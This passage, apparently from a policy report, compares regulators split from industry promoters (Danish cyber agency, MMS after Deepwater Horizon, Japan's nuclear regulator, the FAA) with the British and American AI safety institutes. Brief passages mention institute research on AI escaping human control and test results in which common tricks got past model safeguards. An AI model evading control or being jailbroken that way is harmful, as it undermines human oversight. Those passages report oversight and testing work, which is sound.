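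The government moved only part of the centre. The new minister told parliament that a civilian agency had taken over telecoms security, the work on NIS2 and the role of national IT security authority (Pedersen, 2025, *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 3 fra Folketingets Forsvars-, Samfundssikkerheds- og Beredskabsudvalg*). The service that watches networks for attacks stayed with military intelligence. The civilian agency thus seems to have inherited the dual role that telecoms companies disliked.

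The move lends some support to the argument that a regulator loses useful knowledge when it leaves its host. Behrndtz and Back interviewed staff before, during and after the change. At a meeting in December 2024, managers told departing staff to hand in their access keys at once and gave them new ones that opened fewer doors. One employee said it was impossible to do the job properly without access to intelligence. Another compared contacting a foreign spy service from the new ministry to the food agency ringing up British intelligence. These employees had just lost status as well as access, and nobody has measured whether their advice got worse.

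The ministry's review had also warned that a move might lead Denmark to build parallel capacities. The civilian ministry has since started setting up its own cyber operations centre and monitoring network. Ministeriet for Samfundssikkerhed og Beredskab's *Aktstykke nr. 193* (2026) set aside 89.3 million kroner (about €12 million) for them in 2026. The new network may cover organisations that the military one does not, but some duplication seems likely.

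It is too early to say whether enforcement has changed. In a December 2025 presentation, the new agency, Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed (2025), described its approach as dialogue instead of sanctions. But it planned to punish organisations that did not actively work on compliance, and acknowledged that the law requires it to use sanctions when the conditions are met. Other authorities supervise most sectors. Because the NIS2 law came soon after the move, either the law or the move could cause a later rise in sanctions.

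### The board that criticised Microsoft

The US Cyber Safety Review Board could not fine anyone or compel testimony, but it published one of the harshest official judgements of a large technology company. President Biden's administration set it up in 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security and modelled it on the board that investigates air crashes. Its members came from government and industry.

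In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China broke into email accounts at US government institutions through Microsoft's systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report found that "Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Rosenzweig notes that the report also blamed Microsoft for missing the theft of a critical key until a customer alerted the company. Within weeks, Microsoft's chief executive told staff to put security above other priorities, and the company tied part of its top managers' pay to security goals. The report was probably not the only cause, since Microsoft had started a security programme months earlier. Still, the published findings seem to have influenced the company more than many fines would have.

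The board was not always bold. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies breached many federal agencies, but it never completed that review. Some of its members also worked for Microsoft's competitors, so critics had reason to question its neutrality.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in a memo that cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to national security priorities, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The dismissals also ended the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary, told senators he supported the decision and that the review board would return "at the right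 time", MeriTalk reported. The board had not returned by late November 2026.

The Microsoft report was probably not the reason, since it had come out nine months earlier, under another president, and the memo covered every committee. The more direct loss was the board's new inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine American telecoms companies.

Members of Congress have since tried to revive such a board and add AI to its remit. Senator Ed Markey's September 2026 proposal would also let investigators examine oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

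A statute would make a new board harder to abolish but would not guarantee that it could work. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board by statute, but in the same week as the memo, Axios reported, the White House asked all three of its Democratic members to resign. The board soon had only one member, too few to open a new investigation.

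## Accident inquiries and the splitting of regulators from promoters

The best-known arguments for separating safety regulation from industry promotion come from official inquiries into disasters. Unlike the American board that criticised Microsoft, many of these inquiries could compel testimony and documents, so they can show what officials knew and why they failed to act, which counts of fines cannot show.

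Inquiries are weak evidence about placement, however, because governments investigate failures. If ten countries combine safety and promotion in one agency and one of them has a disaster, its inquiry will find a combined mandate and have little reason to look at the other nine. The effects of reforms after a disaster are also hard to judge, because the reforms usually bring new money and powers, and a frightened industry may be more careful for a while under any structure. Inquiries are better at tracing how a decision went wrong than at estimating how much placing the regulator elsewhere would have helped.

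### The US offshore regulator before the 2010 spill

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated the safety of their drilling. On 20 April 2010 a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would split MMS into three.

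*Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011), by the co-chairs of the national commission on the spill, traced most of the mistakes to bad management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but also criticised the regulator, MMS. The crew had misread a pressure test on the well's cement seal, and no federal rule specified how to do that test or what counted as passing. MMS was short of money and expertise, and pressure from politicians and the industry had often led it to put revenue and permits ahead of safety. The commission wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

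The missing rule directly links the regulator to the accident. It is much less certain that the agency's mixed mandate explains the missing rule, since a pure safety agency with the same few experts might not have written it either. Some MMS staff had accepted meals, trips and sports tickets from oil companies, but the commission's lawyers found no evidence that ethical lapses played a role in the blowout, according to the specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy. The regulator's own inquiry with the Coast Guard also mainly blamed the companies. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, objected in *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) that the agency had overlooked its own part.

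In a history of MMS, Carrigan found that the staff who regulated offshore drilling had little to do with the staff who collected revenue. This casts doubt on the most popular account of the agency's conflict of interest, that it went easy on drilling because it wanted the revenue. In 2008, 56 per cent of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4 per cent in Louisiana, while 69 per cent of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5 per cent in Colorado. The offshore staff did not pass on corrected production figures that the revenue staff needed to check payments.

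Revenue collection was also the part of MMS that kept failing. Between 1986 and 2009, the congressional auditors at GAO wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue and seven mainly about offshore management. If MMS had sacrificed safety for revenue, one would expect it to have collected revenue better. Congress did let the offshore division keep some of the rent that companies paid on their leases, as critics pointed out, but it set the amount in advance. The rent also came only from leases that were not yet producing, so a regulator trying to maximise it would have delayed drilling permits.

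The conflict between leasing and safety is more plausible. One closely integrated division sold leases and inspected rigs. The government designed it that way because the two agencies that shared offshore work before 1982 had coordinated it badly. Carrigan accepts that this structure made it easier for the division to favour development when politicians wanted more drilling. Some of the division's scientists complained that their environmental warnings got too little weight in leasing decisions.

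Politicians wanted more drilling. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, counted the congressional hearings at which Minerals Management Service (MMS) staff testified. Offshore regulation was a substantial topic in 22 of 77 hearings from 1982 to 1995, but in only one of 41 from 1996 to 2009, and that one was mostly about drilling on land. A 1995 law waived royalties on many deep-water leases before there was technology to drill there safely. Less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "today generally don't cause spills". Public opinion had also shifted. In 1990 Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points.

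Carrigan is probably right that the split's supporters overrated structure, because a separate safety agency would have faced the same presidents, Congress and voters, but he may underrate how far a protected agency could have resisted them. He also writes that discussion of MMS's conflicting missions was largely absent before the spill, whereas the Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* states that investigators had already identified conflicts of interest there. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the main scandal before the spill involved gifts to the revenue staff, not the agency's combination of missions.

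Comparisons with other countries don't settle whether separating safety regulation from leasing reduces deaths. Graham and Reilly reported that the United States had a higher rate of deaths in offshore drilling than Britain, Norway, Canada or Australia. Britain and Norway had already separated the two jobs, but Canada's offshore boards did both.

### What changed after the offshore split

The revenue office became separate in October 2010. A year later the rest of the agency split into a leasing bureau and a safety bureau, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Carrigan considers the split largely symbolic. The two bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and planners identified 49 points at which their work depended on each other. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported that the commission's co-chairs thought separation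 within the Interior Department did not go far enough. They wanted an independent safety authority whose head would serve a fixed term spanning more than one presidency, but Congress never created it.

At the same time, the government also suspended deep-water drilling for months, tightened the rules on well design and blowout preventers, and made companies adopt safety management plans. It obtained $29 million in emergency money and asked Congress for another $91 million.

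Penalties were very small before the split. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) put them at about $18 million from January 2000 to September 2011, or roughly $1.5 million a year for the whole industry. For about half the violations, the government's database did not show when the company had fixed the problem. *Analyzing BSEE violation patterns* (Smith, 2013) reports that about a fifth of inspections found a violation and fewer than one in a hundred led to a civil penalty or criminal case. Its totals imply an average of less than $49,000 per penalty case between 1997 and 2013.

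Enforcement then increased. The law firm Liskow & Lewis reported more inspections, more violation notices and larger average penalties in *Offshore Companies Face Surge in BSEE Enforcement Actions and Penalties* (2016). One penalty in 2014 was $1.23 million, about four-fifths of what the whole industry had paid in an average year before the split. The legal maximum was still low, at $40,000 per violation per day until July 2016, when an inflation adjustment raised it to $42,017, according to BSEE's *Incidents of Non-Compliance (INCs)*. Running a deep-water rig can cost about a million dollars a day, so a company could find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to stop work.

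The new structure probably explains only part of the increase. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE still used investigation procedures from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. BSEE had also put its environmental compliance staff back under regional managers, undoing a 2011 reform meant to stop development from taking priority over the environment. Public attention and extra money are more likely causes of the larger penalties, though a bureau that doesn't sell leases may also have been more willing to impose them.

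The split lasted less than fifteen years. In July 2026 the Department of the Interior ordered the leasing and safety bureaus to merge again, arguing in *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* that they duplicated each other's management and computer systems. The order leaves revenue collection separate "to avoid any future potential conflicts of interest". If Carrigan's history is right, the government has kept apart the two jobs that barely affected each other and reunited the two that more plausibly conflicted. The order also justifies the merger by noting that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies. That is true of the blowout's immediate causes, but the national commission had asked for more separation. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators warned the merger could weaken safety oversight.

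The merger's effect will be hard to measure. The two bureaus' combined staff had already fallen from 1,500 to about 1,000, according to Saving Seafood (2026). The department counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, but that number is a weak measure of how vigorously it enforces the rules. The National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) explains that the law requires an inspection of every facility each year. Bud's Offshore Energy found that inspections held roughly steady in 2025 while violations fell. The government had not yet published its accident tables for 2024 or 2025, so outsiders could not tell whether violations fell because the rigs had become safer or because inspectors had become more lenient.

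### Japan's nuclear regulator leaves the industry ministry

The United States set the precedent for splitting a nuclear regulator from a promoter. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974. Carrigan recounts that Congress then gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a research agency. Five years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator. Many of its staff had come from the old agency and still worked as they had there.

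Japan kept its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and called the disaster man-made in its July 2012 report. The commission described the relationship between the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, as a typical example of regulatory capture.

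The commission found that the safety agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could knock out all its power, yet the agency did not make TEPCO prepare for one. The agency also knew of emergency measures that the United States had adopted after the September 2001 attacks and that might have prevented the accident, but it did not tell TEPCO about them. These findings are stronger evidence of capture than anything in the offshore inquiries, because they show that the regulator knew of a danger and did not require the company to act.

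It's less clear how much of this came from the host ministry. The parliamentary inquiry also faulted the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body that was in the Cabinet Office, outside the industry ministry, and had also failed to insist on better protection. The commission had little power, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that leaving the ministry would not have been enough. The inquiry warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

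Japan's government first planned a new agency under the environment ministry. Parliament strengthened the plan and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. The prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with parliament's consent. The law also restricts staff transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

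Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has been much stricter than its predecessor. It issued new safety standards in July 2013, and no reactor in Japan ran between September 2013 and August 2015. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident had restarted. From 2021 to 2023, the authority banned TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

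Some reactors were idle for reasons other than the authority's decisions. Courts stopped some, local politicians delayed others, and some owners closed old plants because upgrades would have cost too much. The law had also changed to let the regulator apply new standards to existing plants. But the Tsuruga refusal and the TEPCO ban were the authority's own decisions, and both hurt companies that the government wanted to generate power. They are among the best evidence that a regulator can become tougher after leaving a promotional ministry.

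The industry ministry has kept some influence. In 2022, as the government returned to promoting nuclear power, the authority's staff held private talks with ministry officials about letting reactors run for longer than 60 years, before the commissioners had discussed the idea. The commissioners approved the change in February 2023 by four votes to one, with the dissenter objecting that it did not make reactors safer. But the authority refused the Tsuruga restart the following year.

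### The US aviation regulator and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) underwent a simpler reform, in which the regulator stayed where it was but lost its duty to promote the industry. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics argued that the FAA had been too gentle with a fast-growing low-cost airline, and that October Congress removed promotion from its mission. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions, only to address a public perception of conflict. The reform therefore shows the effect of changing a regulator's stated duties without changing its working habits.

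Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had made faulty technical assumptions and withheld information, and that the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient. It described cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers.

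The FAA relied on Boeing for much of the certification work. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, and about 45 FAA officials were overseeing about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had not fully understood the flight-control system. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and the FAA had received the information in fragments.

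The FAA did not need a mandate to promote aviation to become reliant on the company. It had delegated work to manufacturers for decades because it could not afford to employ enough specialists, and Congress encouraged it to delegate more in a law passed weeks before the first crash. A committee appointed by the transport secretary was less critical than the House and judged the delegation system sound. Even if it was, officials can question only the parts of a design that they know about and understand. Government testers have the same problem when an AI model's developer controls their access to it.

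The 737 MAX inquiries also show the bias in studying only failures. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no scheduled American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. A researcher who studied only that record would probably recommend the FAA as a model, including its reliance on manufacturers.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. No one died, but the FAA barred Boeing from making more than 38 of the aircraft a month until October 2025. The cap probably cost Boeing far more than any fine the agency was likely to impose. Congress had tightened the certification rules in 2020, but the FAA could already limit production before the two earlier MAX crashes. It was also still in the same department, and had not had a duty to promote aviation for 27 years. It most likely used its power to limit production in 2024 because the two crashes and several inquiries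 had made leniency towards Boeing politically dangerous.

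## AI safety institutes that were moved or redirected: Britain and the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration became stricter without leaving its department. The American AI safety institute also stayed in its department, but since the start of 2025 it has lost at least three directors, changed its name twice and stopped publishing test results. Britain's institute moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and has carried on much as before.

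The British and American heads of government each drew their country's institute closer to them in 2026, so comparing the two helps to separate a host ministry's effect on a testing body from a government's effect. But the comparison covers only two institutes, and the British move is less than five months old.

### Britain: close to the prime minister from the start

The technology investor Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became Britain's institute, reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary. Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and kept it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to build evidence on the risks of advanced AI so that governments could make better policy, with "both AI safety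 and security" in scope.

In February 2025, under Keir Starmer's government, the science secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change mainly narrowed its remit. According to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the defence industry's trade body, ADS, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would work more closely with the national security community. It kept its research on AI systems that escape human control. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services, which made his ministry a possible customer of a company whose models its institute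 tested.

On 22 July 2026 the government of Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, broke up the ministry. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science moved to the business department, telecoms and online safety moved to the culture department, and the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office would direct overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The government said the reorganisation was meant to drive growth and strengthen the centre of government, but did not argue that moving the institute would improve its testing of models.

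| | In the science ministry | In the Cabinet Office |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million in 2025/26 | £60 million a year planned until 2029/30 |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | More than 100 in October 2026 |
| Access to new models | More than 30 models tested by March 2026; early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | No early access to Mythos 5.1; American restrictions lifted by October |
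| Publications | First *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | Letter to the prime minister, November 2026 |
| Power to demand models or punish | None | None |

DSIT had already set the lower budget in its research plan for the years to 2029/30, so the move did not cause it. The plan cuts the yearly amount by about 9 per cent, before inflation, while the number of models and risks to test is growing. The AI Security Institute gives the same figure of 100 or more technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities, but the staffing figures are too rounded to show a small rise or fall.

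### Whether the new host promotes AI more than the old one

The science ministry already promoted the AI industry. Its last annual report (DSIT, 2026), published eight days before the break-up, opens with new AI Growth Zones and a fund for British AI companies. Six of the headline indicators by which the ministry judged itself measured growth and prosperity. Only one covered the goal of trustworthy technology, and it measured the share of adults who come across harmful content online, so no headline indicator covered the institute's work. Biber's reasoning implies that the ministry's officials would neglect the institute, but it grew into one of the largest bodies of its kind, probably because successive ministers valued it for reasons the indicators did not capture, including Britain's standing abroad.

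The institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, which leads on getting civil servants to use AI. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office had just bought for thousands of officials, publishing the finding would embarrass the department. The old ministry had a similar conflict of interest because it also ran the government's digital service, so the move changed the degree of the conflict more than its nature.

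Jade Leung's career shows that the institute's formal host is a poor guide to its links with the rest of government. While the institute was still in the science ministry, she was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credits her with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons, and became the institute's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. The link between testing and the prime minister's AI strategy therefore existed before the reorganisation and has survived it, and it gives the testers and the people responsible for growth a say in each other's work.

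Some outsiders want the institute itself to promote an industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want it to help British firms that test and certify AI systems become trusted suppliers. The government thinks that industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Promoting testing firms would conflict less with the institute's safety work than promoting AI developers would, because testing firms earn more when customers demand more testing. Still, the institute would find it awkward to report that a firm's tests were poor after helping that firm win government contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. They advise against having the institute lead the use of AI in public services, which is now one of its host's main jobs.

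### Losing and regaining access to models

The institute depends on companies to give it access to models before release. This worked well in the first half of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the institute as the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that it had received both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In another answer, a minister said that the institute's findings lead developers to make tangible changes to models before releasing them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). The answer included no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how large those changes were.

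The arrangement failed seven weeks after the move, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British testers, a first for a major model, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency did get a model from the company that week, but it was the older Mythos 5.

The likely reason emerged two weeks later. Politico reported that the White House's cyber director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, and it seems to have complied without any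 published order. The US government had already blocked Anthropic's models from foreign users once that year, so a request from the White House carried more weight than one from London.

The Trump administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the press report of the request and the report of its withdrawal. The interruption lasted at least a month if counted from the news about Mythos 5.1.

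Moving the institute did not cause this, since the White House's stated reason did not concern which British department ran it. The move may have helped to end it. Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, and an institute in the prime minister's department is easier to raise at such a meeting than a unit in a science ministry. But no public account explains why the White House changed its position.

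A proper comparison of access before and after the move would need a list of every major model and whether the institute saw it in time. The government has refused to provide one. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing. Ministers were more willing to discuss Mythos and Fable five months later, when the answer was favourable. Earlier refusals by other companies may never have become public.

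### What the institute has published since the move

Testers have continued to report bad news since July 2026, despite their closeness to the prime minister. On 30 November, Burnham's office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026), which said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a blunt warning from a government body about technology that its host wants civil servants to use. But Burnham was calling for a G20 agreement on AI at the time, and the letter strengthened his case, so it is better evidence that the institute can publish a warning he likes than that it could publish one he dislikes.

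The institute had also published worrying findings under the old ministry. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's December 2025 report found that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them, and that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. A finding that a particular model is more dangerous than its developer admits would be a stronger sign of independence than the report or the letter.

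Parliament has had more trouble getting replies from the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The institute was changing departments during those weeks, so the delay is more likely to reflect disruption than new secrecy. The reorganisation has also made it less clear which MPs should scrutinise the institute. The committee's formal job is to examine the business department, but the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, and the AI minister holds posts in both.

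### The lapsed plan for compulsory testing

The Guardian reported in June 2025 that Labour had planned to introduce a short bill within months of taking office in 2024, requiring companies to hand over large models for Britain's institute to test. Ministers delayed it to stay in step with the Trump administration and because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They then discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Kyle's earlier promise to put voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and to require companies to release safety data.

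This is the clearest British case of promotion weakening oversight. Oversight was weakened because the government's desire for investment kept the institute from receiving the power it was supposed to have, not because the institute was lenient. The delay suited the government as a whole, so a bill from a different ministry would probably have been delayed too.

The new host has not revived the plan. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had by then joined the cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Burnham's four principles for AI, set out at the end of November, included independent verification, but *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that he made no commitment to new laws. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compares the government's task to the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833, after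 laws protecting child workers had failed because the state could not enforce them. But the AI Security Institute's hundred experts lack the powers that Britain's four factory inspectors had to enter a mill without the owner's permission and to punish offences.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want to close gaps in British law. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten, including the lack of a right to see models, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Even a tester with perfect access could therefore not stop a company that read its report and chose to release the model anyway.

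### The United States: one department, three names

The American institute has stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, since the government announced it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | President Biden's administration announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to share models before release |
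| November 2024 | With the British institute, it publishes tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| January–February 2025 | President Trump takes office; the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, leaves |
| June 2025 | The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| September 2025 | It publishes a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
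| April 2026 | The government hires a new director and fires him within days; his replacement resigns a few months later |
| By August 2026 | It stops publishing evaluations, and Congress asks why |
| Autumn 2026 | It becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; reports emerge of staff answering to the White House |

The 2025 American renaming changed the institute's mission more than Britain's did. Lutnick said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre would still test models for cyber and biological risks, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That last task gives the testing body itself a mandate to promote American business, in addition to the Commerce Department's general duty to do so.

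Its publications fit the new mission. In 2024 the institute reported that well-known tricks usually got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model. In 2025 the renamed centre reported that a DeepSeek model had complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The DeepSeek finding may well be accurate, but a department that promotes American companies has a strong reason to publish it, just as Britain had little to lose from criticising Huawei.

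The centre's budget, by contrast, has not changed. It was $10 million in 2024/25, under Biden, and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives the same figure for November 2026. That is about an eighth of the British budget. Neither president funded a large testing body, so the centre was short of money before its recent troubles.

The Associated Press calls the centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but that label guarantees little. The centre's director has no protected term, and one was dismissed in April 2026. The head of NIST now also serves as acting director.

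The reason for the halt in publications is not public. It could be political pressure, the lack of a permanent director with the authority to approve reports, or greater secrecy around the centre's work. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tests under such a framework could be continuing without any public record.

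### Two readings of the White House's role

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. No public order has changed the centre's formal place in the Commerce Department.

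Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please technology companies. This is easier to do and harder to prove when the reporting line is informal. An official usually has to sign a department's decision to overrule its testers, but a White House aide can phone to suggest delaying a report and leave no record. A small centre without a permanent head would struggle to refuse.

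Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Its work certainly had little influence where it was, and the White House now makes US decisions on AI safety. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). A week earlier, according to The Straits Times, it had announced that developers must report security incidents with their models. The lack of such a rule is one of the gaps British MPs want their own government to fill. A task force that makes such demands needs people who can tell a serious incident from a trivial one.

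The two readings are compatible, because the centre's staff could gain influence while the public can no longer see their work. Moving three senior people out of a body with a $10 million budget might strengthen the White House but leave the centre with nobody to run its tests. If the optimistic reading were true of the centre itself, one would expect a permanent director, a larger budget request and new published evaluations, including some of American models. None of these had appeared by early November.

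The timing also suggests that the White House reporting line did not cause all of the centre's problems. Two directors had left and the publications had stopped before news of this arrangement first appeared. The reporting line may be a response to a centre that was already failing, or the latest step in political control that began earlier.

### Host or government?

Both institutes changed their missions within five months of Trump's return to office in 2025, while their hosts stayed the same. The president's new appointee directly changed the American institute's mission, while British ministers made a milder change as they tried to stay on good terms with Trump. When Britain's institute did change hosts, its staff numbers and budget plans changed little, and it still warned publicly about weak safety methods.

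The American record is stronger evidence than the British one because the testing body stayed in the same department for three years. The same laboratory published unfavourable results about an American company under one president and was publishing no evaluations by the middle of another's term. The Commerce Department promoted American industry throughout, so its promotional mandate alone cannot explain the difference. The mandate may have made the change easier, since a president who wants a testing body to be gentle with industry meets less resistance in a department that already favours industry.

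Britain's continuity is weak evidence that hosts don't matter. The budget came from a plan that predates the move, and a single letter that suited the prime minister reveals little about the institute's openness. The new host also arrived at the same time as a new prime minister, so if the institute's behaviour changes in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of them caused it. A better test will come if the AI Taskforce wants the government to adopt a model that the institute has doubts about.

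The countries differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. Britain's institute has about eight times the money and a four-year spending plan. Ministers of both main parties have treated it as a national achievement, which makes it harder to dismantle. The American centre has become associated with one president's policies. None of these differences depends on the choice of ministry, though Britain's larger budget is probably due in part to the personal interest of its prime ministers.

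### Testing without the power to punish

Formal independence would have protected the two bodies from only some of what happened to them. A fixed term might have saved the American director who lost his job within days. A legal duty to publish would have made it harder to quietly halt the evaluations, but neither measure would have given the British institute access to Mythos 5.1.

A statutory right to see models would help Britain more, but less than its supporters hope. Such a law works best when a company wants to sell in the country, because the government can make testing a condition of sale. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to a group of American organisations, so Britain had no sale to block. A company that has to choose between a British statute and its own government's wishes will usually obey its own government, which can shut it down. The committee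 of MPs acknowledges that most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

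## Who has used legal power against AI companies

The British and American testing bodies can warn a company about its model but can't force the company to act. Other parts of government can fine AI developers, demand documents or order them to withdraw a product. By early December 2026, several had used such powers, including independent privacy authorities, China's internet regulator and the US Commerce Department.

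The table lists the best-known cases. It leaves out private lawsuits, competition cases and action against people who merely use AI.

| Body | Date | Action | Effect | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent privacy authorities** | | | | |
| South Korea | April 2021 | Fined the chatbot developer Scatter Lab | 103 million won (about $93,000) | Privacy |
| Italy | March 2023 | Ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data | ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks | Privacy, children |
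| South Korea | July 2023 | Penalised OpenAI for not reporting a leak in time | 3.6 million won (under $3,000) | Privacy |
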